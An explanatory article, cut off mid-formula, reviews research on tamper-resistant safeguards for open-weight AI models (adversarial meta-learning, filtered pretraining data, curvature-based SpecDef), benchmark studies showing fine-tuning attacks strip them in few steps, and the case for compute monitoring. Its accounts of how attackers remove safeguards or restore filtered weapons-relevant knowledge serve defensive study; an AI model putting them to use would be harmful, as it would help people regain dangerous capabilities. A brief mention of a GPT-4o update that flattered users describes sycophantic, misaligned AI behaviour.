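# Tamper-resistant AI weights and the monitoring of large training runs

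## What is the from-scratch loophole?

Some AI developers publish their models as files that anyone can download, run and retrain. Retraining can remove the safeguards that keep a model from helping with, say, making a weapon, so researchers are trying to build safeguards that retraining cannot cheaply remove. The from-scratch loophole is that, even if they succeed, someone can still train an equivalent model from scratch without safeguards. Closing the loophole would take another measure, most obviously compute monitoring, which means any arrangement through which an authority learns who holds AI chips and what large training runs the chips are used for.

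### Why the safeguard has to sit in the weights

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of simple processing units connected in layers. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, or parameter. These weights determine how the model behaves.

Training sets a model's weights in two main stages. In pretraining, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model that has broad knowledge but has not been trained to behave in a particular way. In fine-tuning, developers train the base model further on a much smaller set of data to change its behaviour or abilities. Fine-tuning needs far less computation but can still change the model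 greatly. *AI Model Registries* (2024) gives the example of GPT-3, which only continued whatever text it received until fine-tuning on human feedback turned it into the conversational ChatGPT.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights. A closed model's weights stay on the company's own servers, and customers send in their questions, so the company can put filters around the model, watch for abuse and ban customers. It can also withdraw a version. In April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this case with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. If OpenAI stopped distributing that model, every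 existing copy would still work.

Filters work no better than recalls. A filter is a separate program that checks what goes into the model or comes out of it, so a person running the model at home can choose not to run the filter. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) mentions the image generator Stable Diffusion, which came with a filter that replaced offensive pictures with a blank. Users could remove it by deleting a few lines of code, and one posted a tutorial on Reddit showing how to do it in five seconds. The weights are the only part a downloader can't remove without losing the model, so a safeguard has to be in the weights to survive publication.

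A safeguard has to be in the weights, but that is far from enough. The usual safeguard in the weights is fine-tuning that makes the model refuse harmful requests, and anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune in the opposite direction. Some developers have tried fine-tuning methods designed to withstand this, but according to *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the UK AI Security Institute, an attacker can undo the current ones in minutes with a few dozen training examples. The institute, a government body that tests AI models, rates another approach more highly, which is to remove dangerous material from the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives attempts to undo it, and the removal cost is the computation or money an attacker must spend to undo the safeguard and recover the blocked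 ability.

Only one person has to pay that cost. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that once a capable team has stripped a model's safeguards and published the result, people with no skill can download it. The same must be true of a model that somebody trains from scratch and publishes, though the document does not discuss that case.

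### Counting the work in FLOP

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of single arithmetic operations it uses. For language models there is a handy rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the rule counts every token the model processes during training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes two, because the chip multiplies by each weight and adds up the results. Working out how to adjust each weight afterwards takes about four more.

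A fairly small model might have 8 billion parameters and be pretrained on 15 trillion tokens of text. By the rule, pretraining takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Downloading this model and fine-tuning it on 2,000 examples of 500 tokens each, a million tokens in all, would take 4.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, fifteen million times less. An NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in real training. One H100 would finish the fine-tuning in two minutes but would need about 57 years for the pretraining. A thousand of them would need three weeks for the pretraining.

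The rule is rough. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, only those weights count. The rule also leaves out failed runs and preliminary experiments, which a team starting from scratch can hardly avoid. But these errors are small compared with a factor of fifteen million. Work on tamper resistance has concentrated on fine-tuning because an attacker who can fine-tune a model in two minutes on one chip has little reason to spend three weeks training one on a thousand chips.

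Tamper-resistant weights are supposed to change that choice by raising the removal cost towards the rebuild cost, which is the cost of training a model with the same dangerous ability without using the protected weights. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The rebuild cost may be lower, because somebody who wants one dangerous ability may not need a leading system.

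### Finish line or out of scope

The loophole has been explicit in the literature from early on. In a 2022 paper, revised in 2023, Henderson and colleagues proposed training models to adapt badly to harmful tasks and normally to everything else. They aimed to raise the cost of harmful fine-tuning until "an adversary would rather start from scratch than use the pretrained model".

Henderson and colleagues also turned the goal into a measurement. For a chosen level of performance on the harmful task, they take the computation needed to reach it from random weights, where every untrained network begins, and subtract the computation needed to reach it from the published weights. The difference is how much computation the published model saves the adversary, which is a large amount for an ordinary model. An ideal protected model would save zero or less on the harmful task while still saving a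 large amount on harmless ones. A companion measure fixes the number of training examples instead and compares how well the two starting points perform after learning from them. They tested only the companion measure, on a very small language model that they wanted to keep from learning to identify people's gender from their biographies. The protected model learned the task about as badly as a network with random weights. They left measuring computation to later work.

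The work involved in training "from scratch" depends on the ability. A random network can learn a narrow task, such as spotting gender, from a modest number of examples, so starting over takes little compute. For an ability that rests on broad scientific knowledge, starting over includes pretraining. Some papers use the phrase for much less. *Token Buncher* (2025), which proposes a defence against harmful reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, estimates that building a harmful model "from scratch" takes 500 to 2,560 chip-hours, some 270 to 1,400 times as much as such an attack. But that estimate starts from a pretrained base model and covers only the stage that teaches it to follow instructions, so it assumes that somebody has published an unprotected base. The from-scratch loophole concerns an attacker who has no such base and must do the pretraining too.

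Henderson and colleagues also note that an attacker with a resistant model could reset parts of the network, or in the extreme most of it, but would lose the benefit of the expensive pretraining. This implies more than they conclude from it. Resetting the whole network leaves random weights, and training from those is training from scratch. The removal cost can therefore never exceed the rebuild cost, however good the safeguard. Once the two are equal, improving the safeguard no longer raises the attacker's cost.

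Later authors have much the same goal. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, and hope only to make this "sufficiently onerous". Tse and colleagues want removal to take efforts "more comparable to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning". In all of this work, the defender succeeds if removing the safeguards takes as much effort as training a model from scratch.

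In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) study how far a developer can slow down the harmful fine-tuning of published weights. They exclude attackers with the budget to train a model from scratch or to distill the published one, that is, to train a new model on its outputs. This is reasonable for their purposes, because a theorem about how fast one set of weights can change has no bearing on someone who never touches those weights. But it leaves out the attackers most likely to be able to afford a rebuild, which are states. Rosati and colleagues themselves conclude that even needing a substantial training budget would deter only attackers with little skill and few resources, and would not stop a state that wanted weapons.

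One paper treats training from scratch as the point at which a defence has succeeded, the other leaves it out of scope, and neither says who should prevent it. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024), an earlier paper from the second group, says in its limitations section that attackers able to train from scratch "would be better tackled by compute governance solutions". The paper defines two grades of resistance. Under strong resistance, no amount of harmful fine-tuning gets the model past a set level of harmfulness. Under weak resistance, fine-tuning can get it there, but only after more training steps than the attacker can afford. Both definitions concern training that begins from the published weights, so even strong resistance would leave the loophole open. The paper also assumes that the cost of training a highly capable model will continue to exclude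 most attackers. That assumption may not hold. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024), to which the paper refers readers, expects progress in hardware and software to keep lowering the cost of any given level of ability, and so to weaken many controls on computing power.

### The two policies together

The proposal combines two policies. Developers would publish potentially dangerous models only with safeguards that cost nearly as much to remove as rebuilding the model would. Rebuilding would still be possible, but it needs a large training run. An authority that knows where the AI chips are could deter rebuilding by requiring the chips' owners to report such runs and by looking for unreported ones. Each policy is meant to cover what the other misses, because a two-minute job on one chip is far too small for anyone watching large runs to notice,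 and a rebuild doesn't use the protected weights. This pairing is an inference from separate claims in the papers above, none of which sets it out in full.

In reviewing the policies of their day, Henderson and colleagues observed that export controls on AI chips may restrict pretraining but do little against small-scale adaptation of weights that are already public. They presented resistant weights as a supplement to such measures. They did not ask whether chip controls might stop an adversary who, because of resistant weights, would now rather train a model from scratch.

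Few people have asked, partly because different groups mostly study the two subjects. Machine-learning researchers work on tamper resistance, while people who study regulation, chips and treaties work on compute monitoring. Casper and colleagues list sixteen open technical problems for open-weight models and place governance strategies outside their scope. Tse and colleagues cover governance, from the developer's internal committees to the websites that host the files, but not the monitoring of training runs. Sastry and colleagues treat computing power chiefly as a way to govern the largest and most advanced models.

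*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) is an exception, since it puts both subjects in one table. It lists safety tests before release, legal liability for those who deploy modified models, verifiable logs of training runs, and limits on how much computation anyone may use without such a log, all as defenses against the removal of safeguards by fine-tuning. It says these layers must work together. But it directs the logs and limits at the fine-tuning itself, which looks like the wrong target. The fine-tuning in the example above took less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and a limit low enough to catch that would catch almost everything anybody does with an AI chip. A higher limit would still have some chance of catching the rebuild, which takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

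## How can weights be made to resist retraining?

Fine-tuning is too small for monitoring to catch, so the weights themselves have to withstand it. It changes the weights in many small steps. In each step, a program takes an example of the text the attacker wants and computes the loss, a number that is high if the model gives that text a low probability. The program then computes the gradient, which shows how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A setting called the learning rate determines how far the weights move.

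Some researchers try to obstruct retraining by training the model in advance against simulated attacks. Others keep dangerous material out of the pretraining data, so an attacker has to teach the model the subject from the beginning. Developers can also rearrange the weights so that a training step of normal size ruins the model.

### Simulated attacks

Henderson and colleagues based their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring, on meta-learning, which adjusts a model's starting weights according to the results of later training. Other researchers had used meta-learning to find weights from which a model learns quickly, but Henderson and colleagues used it to find weights from which a model learns slowly.

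In the inner loop of each round, a simulated attacker copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on the harmful task for a few steps. The outer loop then measures how well the copy does the task and changes the original weights so that the next copy will do it worse. The same update also improves the original on a harmless task, because otherwise it could make the model fail at the harmful task by making it forget everything. The method also keeps tuning the attacker's learning rate, which makes the attacker better.

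On yes-or-no tasks, a model that gets every answer wrong is as useful to an attacker as one that gets every answer right, because the attacker can reverse the answers. Henderson and colleagues therefore let the simulated attacker rescale or flip the answers before the outer loop measures the attacker's success.

The model in their gender experiment was BERT-tiny, a small version of a 2018 language model that classifies text instead of writing it. It still had to be able to sort the same biographies by profession. They replaced every pronoun with "they" or "their" because gender was otherwise too easy to learn, and even a network with random weights reached over 90% accuracy after ten examples. After 50,000 rounds of training, they gave an attacker 50 tries at finding good fine-tuning settings, and repeated the search six times. Simulating just 16 steps kept the attacker close to the performance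 of random weights in attacks of up to 1,000 steps, whereas an older method that simulated no steps gave no protection. But profession was also the harmless task used in training, so the experiment doesn't show whether a protected model can still learn other harmless tasks.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, took the approach to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), starts by adding an ordinary safeguard, which suppresses the dangerous knowledge but need not survive fine-tuning. Then come 750 rounds of training against simulated attacks of 64 steps each. In each round, TAR changes the weights to reduce

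λ₁ × (average of T over the simulated attacks) + λ₂ × R

T is the tamper-resistance loss, which TAR measures on dangerous text after each simulated attack. R is the retain loss, which rises if the unattacked model gets worse at predicting harmless text or if its internal activity on that text drifts from what it was before. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two losses; for biology they were 4 and 1.

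Much depends on the choice of T. Henderson and colleagues had maximized the attacker's own loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this on Llama, the loss rose sharply for the first few steps of an attack and then fell, so the attacker only had to keep training. They switched to entropy, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over all possible next tokens. With that change, the simulated attacks eventually failed at every step.

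TAR also approximates how the original weights affect the outcome of an attack. An exact calculation would have to trace their influence through all 64 steps. TAR instead computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it directly to the original ones, as though the attack had moved every weight by a fixed amount.

Tamirisa and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions cover expert knowledge that is closely related to weapons work but not itself hazardous, and guessing scores 25%. They ran 26 different fine-tuning attacks for biology and 24 each for chemistry and cybersecurity, with 500 steps per attack by default. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

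| Blocked subject | WMDP, no safeguard | WMDP, TAR after attacks | Other subjects, no safeguard | Other subjects, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

RMU, an earlier method that scrambles the model's internal representation of dangerous text, lowered the biology score to 31.2%, but the same attacks raised it back to 64.9%. TAR resisted the attacks far better, but accuracy on other subjects fell by 10.6 points on average. In the biology version, the model lost 30% of its margin over random guessing, which is a large loss for a developer who wants people to use the model.

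TAR was less effective at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary one, and the TAR model's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3. Even the knowledge safeguard was weaker against some unusual learning rates and against attacks that train only a small set of added weights. Training against simulated attacks seems to protect mainly against similar ones, and other groups have since broken TAR with ordinary fine-tuning.

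Tamirisa and colleagues assume that an attacker won't use a significant fraction of the pretraining compute, "since at that point they could train their own model without safeguards". Their tests stopped far short of that. Even if each of the 500 steps had used 100,000 tokens, the attack would have used 50 million. Pretraining a model of this size on 15 trillion tokens takes 300,000 times as much.

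Longer simulated attacks might help, but TAR runs new ones in every round, so lengthening them soon takes too much compute. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), by a team largely from Tsinghua University, presents a method called PATCHER that needs less. PATCHER runs one attack of 300 steps and saves the attack vector, which is the difference between the attacked weights and the original ones. For the next 1,000 steps, it trains the model to respond safely both with and without that vector added to its weights. The cycle runs 15 times, with a new attack each time. This takes 4,500 steps of simulated attack, whereas running a new attack for every defensive step would take 4.5 million. An old attack vector stays useful for a while because the weights change so little at each step.

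In the main test, attackers fine-tuned a protected 1.5-billion-parameter model for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 mathematics problems. The model gave harmful answers to 18.2% of the requests in one benchmark, compared with 56.0% for a model with ordinary safety training. Training against simulated attacks of 50 steps gave little protection. Lengthening the attacks to 300 steps helped a great deal, but lengthening them further helped much less. PATCHER took only 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training.

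The protection again depended on which attacks the developers had simulated. When the harmful examples came from a different collection, PATCHER's figure on the same benchmark was 71.4%, hardly better than the 76.1% for ordinary safety training. The protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew.

### Filtered pretraining data

TAR has to suppress knowledge that is already in the weights, and suppressed knowledge tends to return. Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods, which suggests that those methods had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. If a model was never trained on the material, there is no hidden knowledge for fine-tuning to restore.

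In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by pretraining models from scratch with and without text on biology that could help make weapons. To find this text, they first used a language model to extract a blocklist of key terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subjects, then searched the pretraining data for those terms. Nearly 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of the terms to need a closer look. The rest could go to a small classifier trained to separate dangerous biology from ordinary biology and general text. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation for training.

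In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, 8.4% of those in the main stage of pretraining. A milder version used the classifier in the short final stage, where models train on selected, higher-quality text. This roughly halved the number of documents removed in that stage. Neither version noticeably harmed abilities outside biology.

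The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens, which by the rule of thumb takes 2.3 × 10²² FLOP. O'Brien and colleagues attacked them by fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the unwanted material, in about 10,000 steps. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance at the end, while safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Filtering also remained effective after harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes dangerous text.

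The 305-million-token attack took 17 hours on two chips and used about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/1,800 of the pretraining compute. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this "is not a very large amount" and that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more. They expect data to be the bigger obstacle. The WMDP materials cost over $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly hazardous text might be even harder to assemble.

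The data may be less of an obstacle than that suggests, because the removed documents came from a public collection of web pages. O'Brien and colleagues withheld those documents but published their filtering code, so an attacker could run a similar filter and keep what it rejects. If the removed documents are of average length, they contain about 42 billion tokens. Training on all of them would take a thirteenth of the compute used for the original pretraining, and should restore most of what the filter removed, provided that a model learns the subject about as well late in training as it does early on. If so, the removal cost for a filtered model can't get close to the rebuild cost, no matter how thorough the filter is.

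A filter also can't stop a user from supplying the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert but trivial with the right research abstract. Given the abstract, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves. This is a fair defence of filtering when one abstract answers the question, but it is less convincing for a more capable model that could combine and explain many papers its user couldn't follow.

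Filtering also does not work for every kind of harm. Models trained without toxic text, for example, did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove precise scientific knowledge because it comes from a small share of documents, whereas tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime do not require particular facts.

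Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, later removed single tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about a 30th. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models. These fractions measure how little medicine the models learned in pretraining, not how much retraining would undo the filtering, which depends on how quickly a model learns medicine afterwards.

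All filters depend on finding the dangerous text, and accurate labels for billions of documents are hard to get. Developers can instead steer the dangerous knowledge into particular weights during pretraining and then delete those weights. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), this can work even when developers have identified only half of the harmful examples.

A developer could go further and try to train the model to be bad at the subject. O'Brien and colleagues tried adding documents full of false biology, but this often made their filtered models score higher on the dangerous questions. They think the false documents may have made the models familiar enough with biology to guess well. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success with a blunter method. They filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data and then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one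 step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents.

They then counted the tokens of medical fine-tuning a model needed before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. At about a billion parameters, the filtered model needed 100,000 tokens and the suppressed model 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. In their smallest model the ratio was only 3. It's encouraging that the ratio grew with model size, but 2.09 million tokens is only a ten-thousandth of the model's pretraining data. Predicting papers isn't the same as knowing medicine, though. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack well past that point, and the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the filtered one.

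### Steep curvature

Rosati and colleagues tried to slow down fine-tuning on any subject. Their method, spectral deformation (SpecDef), relies on the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes as the weights change.

The loss can resemble a valley with steep sides and a floor that slopes gently down to the lowest point. Fine-tuning has to move along the floor, but it uses the same learning rate in every direction. Steps that are too long overshoot the floor and land higher up the opposite side each time.

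Suppose that x is the distance from the lowest point in one direction, and that the loss in that direction is Lx²/2, where L is the curvature. The gradient is then Lx, and a step with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηL)x. If ηL is greater than 2, the distance grows with every step and the training diverges. A safe choice is η = 1/L for the steepest direction. With a curvature of 100 across the valley and 1 along it, the learning rate is 0.01, so each step covers 1% of the remaining distance along the floor, and covering half the distance takes 69 steps. If the curvature across the valley is 1,000 instead, the learning rate falls to 0.001 and covering half the distance takes 693 steps.

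A real model's loss is more complicated. Rosati and colleagues give bounds on the number of steps, k, for two general cases:

ordinary gradient descent: k ≥ L²D²/ε²

Nesterov's accelerated method: k ≥ √(2LD²/ε) − 1

L now stands for the smoothness constant, which is at least as large as the steepest curvature. D is the distance from the starting weights to the weights that training is heading for. ε sets how nearly finished training must be, by limiting the remaining slope for gradient descent and the remaining loss for Nesterov's method. Nesterov's method applies to bowl-shaped losses and is the fastest possible using gradients alone. A tenfold rise in L multiplies the bound by 100 (10²) for gradient descent but by only about 3.2 (√10) for Nesterov's method, so a defender would have to raise L 10,000-fold to slow Nesterov's method a hundredfold. Both bounds give the number of steps that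 guarantees success in the worst case, and an actual attack may need fewer.

A defender can try to increase two quantities in the formulas, D and L. D can't be increased much, because a pretrained model's weights are already close to good weights for most tasks. Rosati and colleagues also considered trapping the attacker's training in a local minimum, where a small step in any direction increases the loss. Henderson and colleagues had thought of their own method this way. But such minima seem to be rare in large networks, and finding one is computationally intractable, so the remaining option is to increase L.

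A model with a single weight shows how to raise L without changing what the model does. Suppose its output is its input times a weight of 1. Replacing that weight with two in a row, 10,000 and 0.0001, leaves the output unchanged because they multiply to 1. But if a fine-tuning step adds 0.0001 to the second weight, the output doubles, whereas adding 0.0001 to the original weight would have changed the output by 0.01%.

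SpecDef does this to whole layers. A layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, which stretches the input by different factors, called singular values, in different directions. SpecDef picks five layers at random, multiplies the 25 largest singular values in each by a number α, and adds a layer next to each altered layer to cancel the effect. Even with an α of one billion, scores on standard tests changed by no more than about a point. SpecDef doesn't need lengthy training as TAR does, and altering ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took less than 15 seconds.

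An attacker then has no good learning rate. A normal rate makes the training diverge, and a rate low enough to avoid this changes the weights so little that the model learns nothing. Rosati and colleagues tested SpecDef on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after another method had suppressed its knowledge of dangerous biology. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning raised the model's WMDP biology score from 20% to over 60% in 20 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With α at 10,000, every run wrecked the model almost at once, whatever the learning rate. They count this as a success for the defence because a wrecked model is no use to the attacker. Training methods that take curvature into account did not get round SpecDef, although the best of them, Muon, still worked at an α of 1,000.

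A multiplier that is too small can help the attacker, because steeper slopes make each training step more effective as long as the training doesn't diverge. In one test of fine-tuning for harmful answers, a multiplier of 1,000 cut the average attack from 293 steps to 33.

### Behaviour, knowledge or all training

The methods differ in what an attacker must do to defeat them. PATCHER, like TAR when applied to refusals, protects the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. The model keeps any dangerous knowledge it had, so the attacker needs only examples of a model complying with such requests. These examples are easy to get and need not contain any real secrets.

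Filtering keeps a body of knowledge out of the weights, so an attacker must add it through fine-tuning or supply it in the prompt. The version of TAR for weapons knowledge has the same aim but starts from weights that already contain that knowledge. Filtering therefore looks more durable, but it has to happen before or during pretraining. A developer who discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model would have to pretrain the model again to apply filtering.

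SpecDef blocks all further training, so developers who use it don't need a collection of dangerous text and don't have to decide in advance which abilities are dangerous, as they must with the other methods. But it obstructs a hospital fine-tuning the model on its own records as much as someone seeking a weapon, and much of the reason people want a model's weights is to adapt it. SpecDef also doesn't remove what the model already knows, which anyone can still ask for in a prompt, so its use is to keep another safeguard from being trained away. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) aims more narrowly to stop a published model from learning one chosen ability from new data, while keeping it useful for everything else.

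Developers can combine these methods. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding circuit breaking to their filtered models made them more resistant to prompts full of worked examples and to direct interference with their internal activity. Filtering and SpecDef might also complement each other, since filtering would leave little dangerous knowledge in the model and SpecDef would make it hard to train that knowledge in. In principle, SpecDef could raise the removal cost to the rebuild cost, because weights that nobody can train are no better a starting point than random ones. In practice it falls short, because an attacker who understands the method can restore fast training by adding layers to the model, as Rosati and colleagues themselves prove.

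## How much effort does it take to undo these safeguards?

Undoing these safeguards usually takes very little effort. People who test defences they didn't design tend to break them much sooner than the designers' own experiments suggest. Casper and colleagues found that papers proposing defences often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, while the best result that outside testers had confirmed was several hundred training steps. Part of that gap arises because a step usually processes several examples. In a 2025 conference talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper put the figure lower, at a few dozen steps, or a couple of hundred at best, for safeguards added after pretraining. Filtering the pretraining data improved on that about tenfold.

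### Restoring harmful answers

Defences are hard to compare when each team tests its own differently. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) put 21 open-weight models through the same nine kinds of tampering. Two were ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, which can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. Six trained the model on harmful data, and one interfered with its internal activity while it ran, without changing the weights.

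They scored each tampered model from 0 to 1 by how fully, specifically and convincingly it answered harmful requests. For each model and kind of tampering, they made 40 attempts with different settings and kept the highest score among those that lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. Without that limit the scores can mislead, because a badly damaged model may agree to anything but probably can't help much with anything difficult. When they pushed Qwen3-8B to be as harmful as possible, its accuracy on the test fell from 59% to 18%.

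Even with the condition, each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. Most had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but two larger models that Hossain and colleagues tested separately did no better.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had already defended. TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks, resisted attack best, lowering the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76. But it also lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from about 45% to 18% before any attack, which leaves ordinary users as well as attackers with a poor model. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, and some from answers in the wrong format. CRL, a descendant of circuit breaking, kept the model's accuracy but gave almost no protection against deliberate attacks, with a worst score of 0.87.

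Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, to three models each. Four defences left the average score under malicious tampering within 0.04 of the undefended score on the two models for which they report the comparison. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Another two defences cut the Llama models' accuracy to below 10%, and tampering still restored the harmful answers.

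TamperBench shows whether an attack can succeed but not how long it has to run. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) studied this by applying six defences to four models, attacking each defended model three times, and measuring its harmfulness repeatedly over 3,375 training steps. All 72 attacks left the model more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.37 on a similar scale from 0 to 1. In most attacks, the rise came within the first third of training, as it did for undefended models. In the most aggressive attacks on Llama 3.1, the six defended versions finished with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended version.

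The one notable exception was a defence called VAA, which kept the harmfulness score of a model named Zephyr below 0.07 throughout. The defended Zephyr answered only 43% of general test questions correctly at release, compared with 66% for the ordinary version, and the harshest attack reduced this to 38%. On another model, harmfulness rose despite VAA, and general ability collapsed. TAR and VAA held up best in their respective tests, but both made the model noticeably worse at other tasks. Casper and colleagues describe the same trade-off in earlier work.

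All of these tests used some form of training or direct interference. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that recent defences also fail against simpler methods.

### Restoring blocked knowledge

The danger from a model that has stopped refusing depends on what it knows, so Rosati and colleagues tested how quickly fine-tuning could restore knowledge that a defence had blocked. The study covered ten existing defences, nine applied to finished models and one based on filtering pretraining data. They trained each model on 1,020 biology questions from the WMDP benchmark and tested it on 255 others. They counted an attack as successful if the model answered more than 60% of the test questions correctly.

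The table shows some of the results. The last column gives the average number of steps at whichever setting worked fastest for the attacker. All the defences listed except TAR and data filtering suppress knowledge or disrupt a model's internal handling of it.

| Defence | Score before the attack (%) | Steps to pass 60% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4 | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9 | 23 |
| Circuit breaking | 25.1 | 23 |
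| RepNoise | 32.5 | 30 |
| NPO | 28.2 | 40 |
| GradDiff | 22.7 | 50 |
| TAR | 29.0 | 66 |
| Filtered pretraining data | 40.8 | 126 |

All nine defences on finished models failed within 66 steps at the attacker's best setting. Each step used six questions, so TAR's 66 steps used about 400, roughly six times as many as the undefended model needed. At other settings the defences lasted a few hundred steps, and at the gentlest setting, seven of the nine lasted all 510 steps of the test. But an attacker needs only one setting that works. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes.

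The figure of 126 steps for filtered data probably understates the work of teaching the model biology. In the earlier result from O'Brien and colleagues, filtered models still showed substantial resistance after about 10,000 steps of training on documents about the missing subject. Rosati and colleagues instead trained on questions from the same benchmark that they used for the test, and a model can learn from such questions how the right answer tends to look. Their filtered model already scored 41% before the attack, well above the 25% expected from guessing. Yet when O'Brien and colleagues had their filtered models complete the answers without seeing a list of options, the models did no better than chance. So some of the 41% probably reflects skill at multiple-choice tests, and some of the gain to 60% may too.

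Even the longer attack took little compute. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such run would take about 10 hours on a single H200, a somewhat newer chip than the H100. They assume that the 17 hours on two chips reported by O'Brien and colleagues covered four runs.

Maiwald and colleagues also directly measured how much effort it takes to undo a filter, in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the weights, and some already leave viral data out of training as a safeguard. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of several sizes with and without viral proteins, then fine-tuned the filtered ones on the removed sequences. They counted a model as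 recovered when it did as well on viral proteins as an unfiltered model of the same size. This is a better threshold than a fixed test score because it shows when an attacker has restored all the ability the filter removed, at least on that measure.

For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, recovery took between 1.4 × 10¹⁹ and 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 12 to 20 hours on one H100. Pretraining that model on about 315 billion tokens took an estimated 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP by the rule of thumb, so undoing the filter took between 1/400 and 1/240 as much compute. The recovered models were only slightly worse on non-viral proteins.

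The data was easy to find here because most of the relevant sequences are public, but it might be harder to find for other subjects. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of methods for making models forget, found that the knowledge came back under every method if training went on long enough. But the attacks were strong only when the attacker had the forgotten material itself. Training on indirect substitutes recovered far less. So when few people have the material, the difficulty of getting it could protect the model better than the safeguard does.

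### A limit on slowing training

SpecDef was the one defence that Rosati and colleagues could not break with ordinary fine-tuning, and they then proved that an informed attacker can undo it. SpecDef makes the loss steep by having a few layers stretch their inputs enormously in some directions. Suppose the largest stretching factor in the model is M. The theorem shows that an attacker who gives the model k times as many layers can reduce that factor to

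M^(1/k)

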